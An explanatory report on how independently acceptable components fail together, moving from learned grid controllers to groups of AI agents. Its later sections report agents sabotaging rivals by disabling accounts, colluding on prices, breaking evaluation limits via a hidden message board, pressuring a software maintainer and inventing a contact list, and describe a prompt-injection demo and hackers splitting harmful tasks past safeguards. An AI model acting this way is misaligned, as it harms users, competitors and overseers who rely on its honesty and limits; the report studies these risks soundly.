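Al-Refai and colleagues used a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid with ten generators. Each controller first learned to copy a conventional one, because controllers that started at random rarely stabilised the grid and so had little success to learn from. The controllers then trained together for 5,000 episodes. Every 100 episodes, the researchers averaged the ten controllers' networks into one, gave every generator a copy, and let each copy adapt to its own generator for 20 more episodes.

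The test covered eight fault locations, three of them new to the controllers, with three different delays before the faulted line tripped:

| Controller | Trials stabilised | Average time to stabilise |
|---|---|---|
| Ten learned controllers | 24 of 24 | 11.95 seconds |
| Central controller with data from the whole grid | 24 of 24 | 43.24 seconds |
| Conventional controllers with only local data | 0 of 24 | None |

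The learned controllers also used 7 to 14 times less control power than the central one.

The result is strong on the simulated grid, but it does not show how much joint training contributed. The learned controllers had access to two neighbours' frequencies and the conventional local ones did not, so the extra information may explain much of the difference. Al-Refai and colleagues plan to test each part of their method separately, and they leave communication delays and corrupted measurements to future work.

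More importantly for a real grid, they did not retest the group after replacing or retraining one of the ten controllers. The averaging also makes the controllers more alike. If the shared network had a flaw, many controllers might make the same mistake at once, much as data centres with similar settings disconnected together in Virginia.

### Batteries trained apart

Liu and colleagues connected controllers that had trained separately. They placed three large batteries on a standard 18-bus low-voltage network, each able to charge or discharge at up to 60 kilowatts. Each battery's controller trained in its own small simulation, built from the readings of a single smart meter. The simulation replaced the rest of the network with one voltage source and one impedance, corrected for the errors this caused, and included no other learned controllers.

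Liu and colleagues first tested the controllers one at a time on the full network model. Each reduced voltage swings and limit violations, mostly by discharging its battery when demand was high. The voltage at one battery still sometimes fell below 0.95 per unit because that battery had reached its maximum power.

When all three controllers operated together, they sometimes charged at the same time and pulled the voltage below 0.95. Each had learned to charge when its local voltage was high, and to act strongly because in training it had to correct the voltage without help. The errors in the small simulations cannot easily explain the failure, since the same controllers had worked well alone despite them.

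This comes close to an interaction failure. Each controller would have passed if the only criterion were reducing violations, and the new violations appeared when the controllers were combined. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing one battery's action would have prevented the new violations. They also show the violations in graphs without giving their number or duration, so their severity is hard to judge.

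They then tried two remedies. In the first, the batteries shared their planned actions and estimated voltages, and each made the smallest change that should keep the voltage within limits. This greatly reduced violations with three batteries but failed with six. The second remedy multiplied every battery's action and usable capacity by a factor between 0 and 1. To keep the voltage within limits, the factor had to be above about 0.5 with three batteries, because lower values made their actions too weak, but below about 0.4 with six.

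No single factor worked for both groups, so adding three batteries meant changing the settings of the first three. Liu and colleagues write at one point that larger groups need a larger factor, but in their results the larger group needed a smaller one. This resembles the four-inverter example, where the safe strength of each response depended on how many inverters were connected.

The first remedy also needs data on how the batteries affect the voltage together. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting it while the controllers run without coordination, but this would expose a real network to the risk before the remedy was ready. A shared simulation could supply the data instead, but it would require the network model that their method was meant to make unnecessary.

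Experiments that train grid controllers separately and then connect them appear to be rare. This one used one small network and at most six batteries, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how common or severe it would be elsewhere.

### Building stability into the rule

Some researchers restrict what a controller can learn, so that every rule it might arrive at meets a stability condition. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, do this for inverters that regulate voltage with reactive power. Their condition is that, for any two patterns of voltage v and v′:

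Σ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′)) × (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) ≤ 0

Here φᵢ is the reactive power set by inverter i's rule. The inverters as a group must counteract changes in voltage. Suppose the voltage rises by 0.02 at two inverters. One supplies 0.10 less reactive power and contributes −0.002 to the sum. The other supplies 0.05 more and contributes +0.001. The total is negative, so this pair of patterns meets the condition, although the second inverter alone would not.

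The researchers build this condition into the neural network's structure, so training cannot break it. The inverters also take partial steps, as in the earlier four-inverter example. If ε is the fraction moved at each step, the proof guarantees that the voltages settle when ε is below 1 and:

ε < 2/(1 + L²‖**X**‖²)

L is the steepest response of the combined rules, and ‖**X**‖ measures how strongly reactive power affects voltage across the network. This limit is conservative because it covers rules of many shapes. For the identical inverters in the earlier example, placed almost at the same point, it allows a fraction of 0.5 for up to five inverters, although up to nine would be stable. ‖**X**‖ grows as more inverters join, so the limit must be rechecked.

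Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a 49-bus model of the University of California, San Diego campus, with 13 solar plants. They trained the controllers to copy the answers of a central optimisation, which is supervised learning and not reinforcement learning. Relative to no control, a combined cost of voltage deviations and power losses fell as follows:

| Method | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
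| Learned controllers without communication | 67.5% |
| Learned controllers that all communicate | 70.6% |
| Central optimisation with data from the whole grid | 80.8% |

Communication between inverters added only about three percentage points, and it may make updates harder. Without communication, each inverter's rule meets the condition by itself, so an owner can replace it with another rule that does the same, as long as the step limit still holds. Inverters that communicate derive their rules from a shared function, so replacing one rule alone could break the guarantee.

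The proof also treats the power-flow equations as linear, ignores the inverters' internal dynamics, and assumes that demand and sunlight barely change while the voltages settle. Under the full equations, the proof covers only disturbances that start close enough to the settling point, and Yuan and colleagues have not calculated how close.

*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) addresses equipment that joins or leaves the grid. Its learned controllers add corrections to ordinary controllers that already keep the grid stable. Each learned controller predicts its local voltage and currents and responds to the difference between prediction and measurement. If the prediction model is exact, the effects of the controllers' own actions cancel out and only outside disturbances cause a difference, so the controllers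 cannot feed an oscillation through the grid.

The controllers also exchange signals, which creates another possible feedback loop. The method therefore limits how much each one can amplify its inputs. In a simplified version where every controller has the same limit and the busiest has d neighbours, the limit is:

1/√(d(1 + d))

It falls from 0.41 with two neighbours to 0.29 with three. When a unit joins or leaves, only new units and those whose connections have changed may need new limits, and no unit needs retraining to restore the guarantee. The limits also hold at every step of any later retraining.

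Saccani and colleagues simulated a small direct-current grid that began with five generating units. They connected a sixth, increased the load, and then disconnected one of the original units. Adding the learned layer to the ordinary controllers cut the largest voltage deviation by 56 to 60% after each event.

This supports the claim that trained controllers can stay in service while the grid changes around them. However, the researchers had trained all the units together, including the sixth, on several expected arrangements of the grid, so they did not test adding a controller that had not been trained with the others. The guarantee also assumes that the ordinary controllers remain stable after every change.

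With an imperfect model, the guarantee requires the product of three numbers to be below 1:

γ_Δ × (γ_F + 1) × γ_R < 1

The proof depends on the product of the model's error, the grid's sensitivity to control, and the strength of the learned controllers. With values from the simulations, this product is about 0.008, so the model's error could grow more than a hundredfold before the proof failed. But the researchers calculated these values only for voltages within 10 volts of their targets.

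Neither method guarantees that voltages will stay within their limits. Yuan and colleagues leave those limits out because inverters may lack the capacity to meet them. Saccani and colleagues penalise large voltage deviations during training, which discourages but does not prevent them. A group of controllers can therefore meet a stability condition and still settle at an unacceptable voltage. The separately trained batteries caused harm by charging too much at the same time, without any growing oscillation.

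### What is in use on real grids

All five experiments were simulations. Yuan and colleagues used recorded demand and solar output from the campus, but their controllers operated only a model of its grid.

In 2020, developers reported that a prototype of learned control software at the Jiangsu control centre of State Grid, China's largest grid company, received data every five minutes and calculated actions to regulate voltage and reduce losses. They tested it on snapshots of the real grid. The prototype shows that such software can produce useful recommendations from live data, but not that it can safely operate equipment without a person or alongside other learned controllers. It is unclear how many learned controllers directly operate grid equipment today.

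Research on the combined risks of learned controllers also relies mainly on imagined cases. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes this research as just beginning. It develops a smart-grid scenario to identify possible dangers, such as AI trading agents that all follow the same strategy and make electricity prices unstable.

None of these studies documents a field failure caused by learned controllers interacting, and the blackout investigations described earlier attribute no failure to such controllers. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety, because there may be few learned controllers in service and investigators might not recognise a failure if one occurred. Control code is usually secret, so an operator may not know that an inverter's control rule was learned. Misoperation statistics also leave out the generator and voltage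 controls that are most likely to be learned.

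## Do groups of AI agents fail together when each one behaves acceptably?

Groups of AI agents often do worse than a single agent on the same job. In some experiments, interaction between the agents explains much of the loss, but its effect is hard to isolate. An agent's specification is usually a prompt in ordinary language, which may leave out something the group needs. A bad result can therefore come from the way the agents' actions combined, from an agent that did its own part badly, or from instructions that assigned a necessary job to no one.

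### Three kinds of group failure

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The report, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, takes this as a premise and does not test it. The four unstable inverters show that it can be true, but it is harder to say how often it matters for AI agents.

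Reid and colleagues list six ways a group of agents can fail when one organisation controls all of them. For example, agents may reinforce one another's mistakes, or agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input. A later report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that work across organisational boundaries.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorts group failures by what the agents are trying to do:

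- Miscoordination: the agents' goals are compatible, but their actions do not fit together.
- Conflict: the agents' goals clash, and they harm each other or third parties in pursuing them.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where other people need them to compete or to act independently.

Of miscoordination, conflict and collusion, only miscoordination closely resembles relay interaction. In San Diego, every owner wanted the grid to stay up, but nobody had compared the protection schemes' settings. Better-matched settings would not resolve a conflict, because the agents' goals are incompatible. In collusion, the agents coordinate well, and their coordination harms everyone else. Conflict and collusion also usually involve agents that change their behaviour in response to one another, whereas a relay's settings stay the same until somebody changes them.

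The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since owners of grid equipment also have interests of their own, such as protecting an expensive transformer.

### When no agent checks the whole

An agent that does its assigned part and ignores the finished product behaves somewhat like a relay that operates according to its settings. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) studied this by giving the same software job to one agent and to a team of nine that all used the same model. The team's project manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of the eight coders, who could not message one another.

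In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of the sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less.

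No program could meet both goals. If it treats n patients, the budget requires:

4,000n + 500(100 − n) ≤ 100,000

This allows at most 14 treatments, so a program within budget could catch at most half of the 28 cases. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance misinformation against page views, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other four models. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor guide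 to its gap on the other.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the human tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Among runs that matched on all three behaviors, the advantage was only 4 points.

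That is good evidence for the sepsis task, although the researchers observed these three behaviours and did not assign them at random. The explanation did not carry over well to the recommender, where the same adjustment only reduced a 12-point advantage to 10 points.

They also tried several changes to the team. These are the average gains in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points:

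| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Make one coder the safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The group chat's gain on the sepsis task and the safety lead's gain on the recommender were not statistically significant. Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. Giving one coder that responsibility, with permission to change any file, worked much better on the sepsis task.

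Whether this counts as an interaction failure depends on each agent's specification. If each coder's specification was its assigned module, the coders may all have met theirs, although the researchers did not test the modules separately. Changing one coder's role also removed the average gap on the sepsis task, as the definition requires. But the project manager knew both goals, so a strict reader could say it failed to assign a necessary job. The single agent is only a point of comparison, since neither it nor the team could pass the test.

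### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closer to testing agents alone. They studied people who each have their own agent but share a resource, and chose requests that a current model could handle by itself. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, with teams whose agents could message each other:

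| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for releasing code | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

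In a fourth setting, agents arranged a group food order or booking in which one user had a particular request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

For the computing budget and the release queue, the researchers also tested an agent serving one user with no competitors. Teams of eight and sixteen did worse than this lone agent on the computing budget, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain most of the loss. But the coordinator also had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests.

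In the computing budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Those that did act had to guess which jobs mattered most from the deadlines and consequences their users described. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they had a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. In the release queue, telling Opus 5 agents the order of priority worked about as well without a lead as with one. Much of the loss in these two settings seems to come from missing information and instructions.

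The clinic results suggest even more strongly that instructions matter. Sonnet 5's agents failed to book some urgent patients in time, and offered many of them an alternative such as a waiting list. The team's success rate rose to 91.8% when the agents were told not to do this, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With Opus 5, it rose to 95.3%. Both teams did better than the coordinator working from the original instructions. Direct messages did not improve results for Opus 5 teams, whose success rate was 81.0% without them and 69.5% with them on the episodes that both versions ran.

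The group orders are the most like relays because timing mattered. Suppose a user wants only a side dish, and their agent sends a message saying so to the agent placing the order. The second agent checks out before the message arrives. Both actions are reasonable, but they happen in the wrong sequence.

In 94 to 99% of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the transaction, but that agent had received it in time in only 47 to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request was preserved in 73% of the Opus 5 reruns with the check and 46% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

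The check changed only the order of events, so the improvement is good evidence that the interaction caused part of the loss. The interaction cannot account for all of the loss, because in 65 to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent behaved unacceptably by making an edit that went against the user's request, such as removing an item the user wanted.

### Experiments with a flaw built in

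Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, cover much more ground, with 15 types of risk, but mostly ran each version of an experiment only three to ten times. They argue that group failures are frequent and that safeguards on single agents cannot prevent them. Several of their experiments, however, include an agent that is already behaving badly:

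| Experiment | Result | Did every agent behave acceptably? |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents recommend a medical treatment | 0 of 10 plans wrong normally, but 10 of 10 when prompts praised one agent's experience | No. The researchers had designed that agent to recommend the wrong plan. |
| One drone agent passes map information to another | False information in all 8 runs | No. The first agent gave the false information. |
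| Three agents trade shares for a user who says never to sell | Agents held on through bad news in all 3 runs | No. Their prompts put protecting the user's money first. |
| Three agents divide up tasks of unequal value | At least one task left undone in 9 of 18 runs | Unclear. The prompts encouraged them to seek rewards but also to consider the group. |

The medical result is still useful because it shows later checks giving no protection against one bad component. The last two agents in the chain, including one assigned to check for problems, accepted the bad plan every time their prompts called its author highly experienced, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong. This is closer to a misoperation that other devices fail to contain than to an interaction failure.

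A fifth experiment fits the definition better. Five agents shared a server that could supply 20 units of computing power, and each could ask for between 2 and 8. If their requests added up to a total S above 20, an agent that asked for P received:

P × (20/S)²

If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4. If one agent then asks for 8, S rises to 24 and that agent gets 5.6, while the other four drop to 2.8. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2. An agent can therefore get more by asking for more, but if they all do it, each gets less than before.

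None of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried eliminated the overload. When the prompt put an agent's own task first, an agent that requested too much was following its instructions fairly faithfully, so the loss looks like an interaction failure. When the prompt put avoiding overload first, the total still exceeded 20, so some agents must have requested more than an equal share of 4. In that version, weak individual behaviour contributed to the loss.

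### Passing alone and failing in a group

The same study includes one direct comparison of a model alone and in a group. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city that shares its name with others. Alone, the model always asked what the user meant. In small teams built from the same model, one agent interpreted the request and passed instructions to the others. That agent guessed every time in all four versions of the test.

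The first agent made its mistake before any other agent had acted, so the others could not have caused it. This makes the result weaker evidence of interaction than it appears. Better explanations are the agent's role and the layout of the team, which sent its output to the other agents with no direct route back to the user. The result does show a weakness in component certification, because a test of a model outside its role may not predict what it will do inside one.

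Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a comparison that depends more on communication between agents. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. One agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups built on Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of episodes, but groups built on the other models did so in only 17 to 36%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

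Each agent's first preference was reasonable given what it knew, and the group had all the information it needed, so the failure arose in the discussion. It is less clear that every agent behaved acceptably there, since an agent with a decisive fact should mention and defend it. Anthropic did not report whether making one agent do so would have changed the group's choice.

### Agents built on the same model

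Copied settings made data centres disconnect together, and copies of an AI model may similarly act together. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar instructions often made the same choice even when they had countless alternatives. In one experiment, 30 agents each named their own new branch of a software project, and 18 chose the same name.

Matching names are mostly harmless, but agents cause problems when they make the same demands on a shared resource. When agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they began submitting requests automatically, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Frequent requests might have worked for a single agent using the system alone, though Anthropic does not report testing that.

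*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) makes it possible to work out the cost of identical choices. At one stage, nine agents had to choose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. They had identical prompts, and some received news that A had just completed a job. The published figures fit a capacity of six jobs at A and two at B. If n agents choose A, the group completes:

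min(n, 6) + min(9 − n, 2)

Sending six or seven agents to A completes eight jobs, but sending all nine completes only six. If each agent instead chose A with 81% probability, independently of the others, the group would complete 7.3 jobs on average. Choosing A is a sensible response to the news for any one agent. The loss comes from all of them responding the same way, and would shrink if even one chose B.

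These experiments measure similar choices, which is not quite the same as correlated errors. The difference matters when people use several agents to check an answer. Suppose three agents each make a mistake 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If the agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra agents add nothing.

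To measure where real agents fall between these extremes, researchers would need to compare how often two agents fail on the same question with how often they would by chance, and repeat the test with agents built on different models. Srinivasan and colleagues found that review by other agents did little for safety, as would be expected if the agents shared blind spots. But each team used a single model, so there was no mixed team for comparison, and the reviewers may simply have kept to their assigned modules. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on the same company's models.

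### Conflict, collusion and the smart-grid scenarios

Anthropic also created a direct conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. The agents soon began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and writing software that repeatedly shut down a rival's work. This was not an interaction failure, because the instructions were incompatible from the start and the sabotage was unacceptable in its own right. Newer models sometimes handled the conflict much better, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

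Collusion is harder to rule out. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Huang and colleagues got less consistent results from three sellers over ten rounds. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed well above cost. They found collusion in one of five runs with basic prompts, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt also gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking personality.

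Cases in which AI sellers keep prices high can meet the formal definition of an interaction failure. Each seller does what its prompt asks, customers pay more, and one seller could end the high prices by undercutting the rest. The resemblance to protection relays is still weak, because the sellers keep prices high by watching and responding to one another.

Darius and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, imagine how similar behaviour could affect electricity prices. In the trading scenario mentioned earlier, a favourable forecast leads several agents to buy power, and the price rises a little. Other agents that follow price trends then buy too. News outlets report the increase, which attracts more buyers, until the price no longer reflects the cost of generation and suddenly collapses. In another scenario, agents that bid for different companies learn that rivals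 will match a price increase, so they keep raising their bids.

Both scenarios are hypothetical. The researchers did not simulate either one, and they assumed AI agents at every level of the grid, from household appliances to trade between countries. They do cite evidence for some of the steps, including studies of herding in energy markets and a simulation in which AI-driven charging companies colluded moderately on price. They also cite US litigation over RealPage, whose software allegedly helped landlords align their rents. That case concerns a real deployment, but of a shared pricing service rather than a group of independent AI agents. Both scenarios also end with a bad price, and a blackout would require further steps, such as a sudden change in power flows that overloads a line.

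### Incidents outside planned experiments

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three prominent cases. OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model put pressure on the maintainer of a public software project. In the third, a hacking group used many Claude agents for espionage.

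The harm in these cases was more serious than in the experiments, but none clearly shows agents that each behaved acceptably causing harm only through their interaction. In the first two, agents broke the limits of their tests. Some of the OpenAI agents justified continuing by pointing to what the others were doing, so the group may have made matters worse. But Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the hidden message board they used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

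The espionage case is more like component certification, because the hackers split a harmful operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Safeguards that checked the tasks one at a time did not block them. But the hackers planned the harmful combination from the start, so this was misuse.

Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired its experiment with the three programming languages, but does not describe that behaviour. Without the agents' instructions and a record of their actions, outsiders cannot tell whether it resulted from an interaction failure, bad instructions, or an agent that misbehaved on its own.

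## Which lessons from the grid carry over to groups of AI agents?

When a group of AI agents causes harm, outsiders can rarely rerun the event as investigators reran the San Diego blackout, because they cannot get the agents' instructions or logs. Most grid practices for preventing interaction failures need the same kind of access. These practices carry over best where someone can both find out how the agents will respond and change those responses.

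### How relays and AI agents differ

| | Protection relay | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What determines its response | Thresholds, delays and logic that an engineer can read | A trained model, a prompt, stored memory and the recent conversation |
| How it affects others | Current, voltage and frequency | Messages, shared files, prices, queues, purchases and software |
| When it changes | When somebody changes a setting | With each model or prompt update, and as its memory fills |
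| Whether it adapts to others' strategies | No | Sometimes |
| Who oversees the group | Grid operators and regulators with legal powers | Often nobody, if the agents belong to different firms |

Because grid protection settings are readable, engineers can find some conflicts by comparing them, such as the one between reclosing times and dip counters in Virginia in 2024. A prompt such as "resolve complaints quickly" has no threshold to compare, but the software around the model often has fixed settings, such as how long an agent waits before retrying a failed request or how much it may spend. Engineers can compare these across agents in much the same way.

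Engineers can also use known equations to work out which devices on a grid can affect one another and how strongly. Agents, however, can affect one another through routes that their owners never planned. An August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes a demonstration in which Zenity Labs used a malicious instruction to make an agent open a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot. A study limited to the agent's approved connections would not have covered the new one.

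Unlike a relay, an agent with a profit goal might look for ways around a new rule. If a marketplace stops sellers' agents from messaging each other, the agents may still keep prices high by watching a public price list, as in Anthropic's experiment. A control that works at first can therefore stop working after the agents adapt.

In other respects agents are easier to study. Nobody can black out San Diego again to try a new setting, but a developer can copy a whole group of agents, repeat a task and change one agent each time. The same model can behave differently from run to run, so one repeat is not enough. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000, a developer needs n runs, where:

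1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95

This gives about 3,000 runs, which may be feasible for a short task. But if ten firms each have three versions of an agent in service, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups, and testing each one 3,000 times would take about 177 million runs. Because agents are easy to copy, developers can study any one group thoroughly, but they still have to choose which groups to study.

Unlike relays, agents can also explain their actions and negotiate, but this helps only if what they say is accurate. Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not match how it acts, and they describe a public experiment called AI Village in which communication spread a mistake. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days,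 although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

### Is automated trading a closer precedent?

Trading firms compete, keep their programs secret, change them often and respond to one another's actions. In these ways, trading programs resemble AI agents more than relays do.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) traces it to E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company had started an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

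This rule created a feedback loop. Fast traders often bought contracts and quickly resold them, which added to trading volume without adding lasting demand. During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that always sells 9% of volume would then sell nearly eight times as fast, even with no more long-term buyers than before.

The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic stop paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and rose 6.4% in 23 minutes. Elsewhere, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

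The flash crash was plausibly an interaction failure. The selling program followed its instructions, and Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that fast traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the fund company could have sold the contracts as a single block or managed the sale by hand. Either might have prevented the crash. But trading records cannot show what the market would have done with a different program, so this evidence is weaker than the San Diego simulations.

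US exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close. They stop it again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% halt occurred four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Halt began | Index at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −7.6% |
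| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and appear to have calmed the market. The group consisted of the exchanges and their industry body, advised by trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its members' own system. A pause gives people time to think but does not remove a real reason to sell, and on three of the four days the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

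A halt can also cause trouble when it covers only part of a connected system. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts on 24 August 2015 in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says safeguards had delayed the opening of nearly half the underlying shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Without current prices for those shares, the funds' own prices fell rapidly, which triggered the halts. A fund that tracked Nasdaq shares was also very volatile, so the New York delays cannot be the whole explanation.

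Automated trading is the closer precedent for agents that buy and sell on one marketplace, because an exchange handles every order and can stop them all at once. The grid is more relevant to agents that also send emails, edit files and use many websites, because its devices have separate owners and no single off switch.

### A register of agents and their settings

A register of agents, modelled on the database of remedial action schemes, would list each agent's owner, model version, tools and permissions, the resources it shares with other agents, and its fixed settings for retries, time limits and spending. A reviewer could then find, for example, that 40 firms' agents all retry a failed payment after exactly 60 seconds.

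Such a register needs an identity for each running agent that can be traced to a responsible owner. Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for this exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities on the open internet. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A register that left out owners could make a few people's agents look like many independent ones.

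The register would also miss undeclared agents. A company may believe that its service agent talks to human customers when some customers have sent their own agents. Even an accurate entry would not show how a model will handle a new request, so the register would be most reliable for fixed software settings and least reliable for the model's judgement.

### Review before connection and after changes

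A marketplace or outside laboratory could test each new AI agent together with the agents already there, as reliability coordinators do for remedial action schemes. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, which covers agents that one organisation controls, recommends staged testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm, along with simulations, data from real use, comparison with a baseline and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Their 2026 report adds tests that introduce corrupted messages, slow replies or a missing agent, to see whether the group contains the problem or amplifies it.

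When other firms refuse to take part in a joint test, a developer can simulate their agents, perhaps with copies of its own. Reid and colleagues consider simulation less valid, and copies of one model may coordinate unusually well or share the same mistakes.

Success in a test may also be a poor guide to performance in a different setting. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business. Better models and oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, greatly improved the results in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

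The S Line scheme showed that a single review is not enough, and agents and their surroundings change much faster than a grid does. If 40 firms each update their agent once a month, the group changes 480 times a year, more than once a day. A full independent review of every change would be impossible.

A more practical approach would be to run a fixed set of group tests automatically after each update, and hold a full review when the results shift or the group grows beyond the size reviewers studied. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with an internal baseline so its owner can notice drift even while other agents change. They also recommend updating the tests, because an agent tested against a few rivals may later face dozens.

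Deciding what counts as a change is difficult too. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" that the original assessment did not foresee. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, notes that this treats modifications as separate events, whereas an agent with a memory may change a little with every task. Retesting on a schedule, rather than only after new software releases, would catch this gradual change.

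### Varied responses and limits on simultaneous action

The simplest equivalent of staged load shedding for agents is a random delay before retrying. Suppose a service that can handle 50 requests per second fails briefly, and 1,000 agents all retry exactly ten seconds later. The service then receives 20 times as many requests as it can handle in a second. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to 40 seconds, the service receives an average of 25 requests per second, half its capacity.

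The service may have to enforce this retry delay. If the delay were voluntary, a firm could get served sooner by having its agent retry early.

Varying the models is harder. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from different companies can therefore share mistakes, and the agents in AI Village that searched for the invented list were a mixed group. Variety also makes testing harder because there are more combinations to try.

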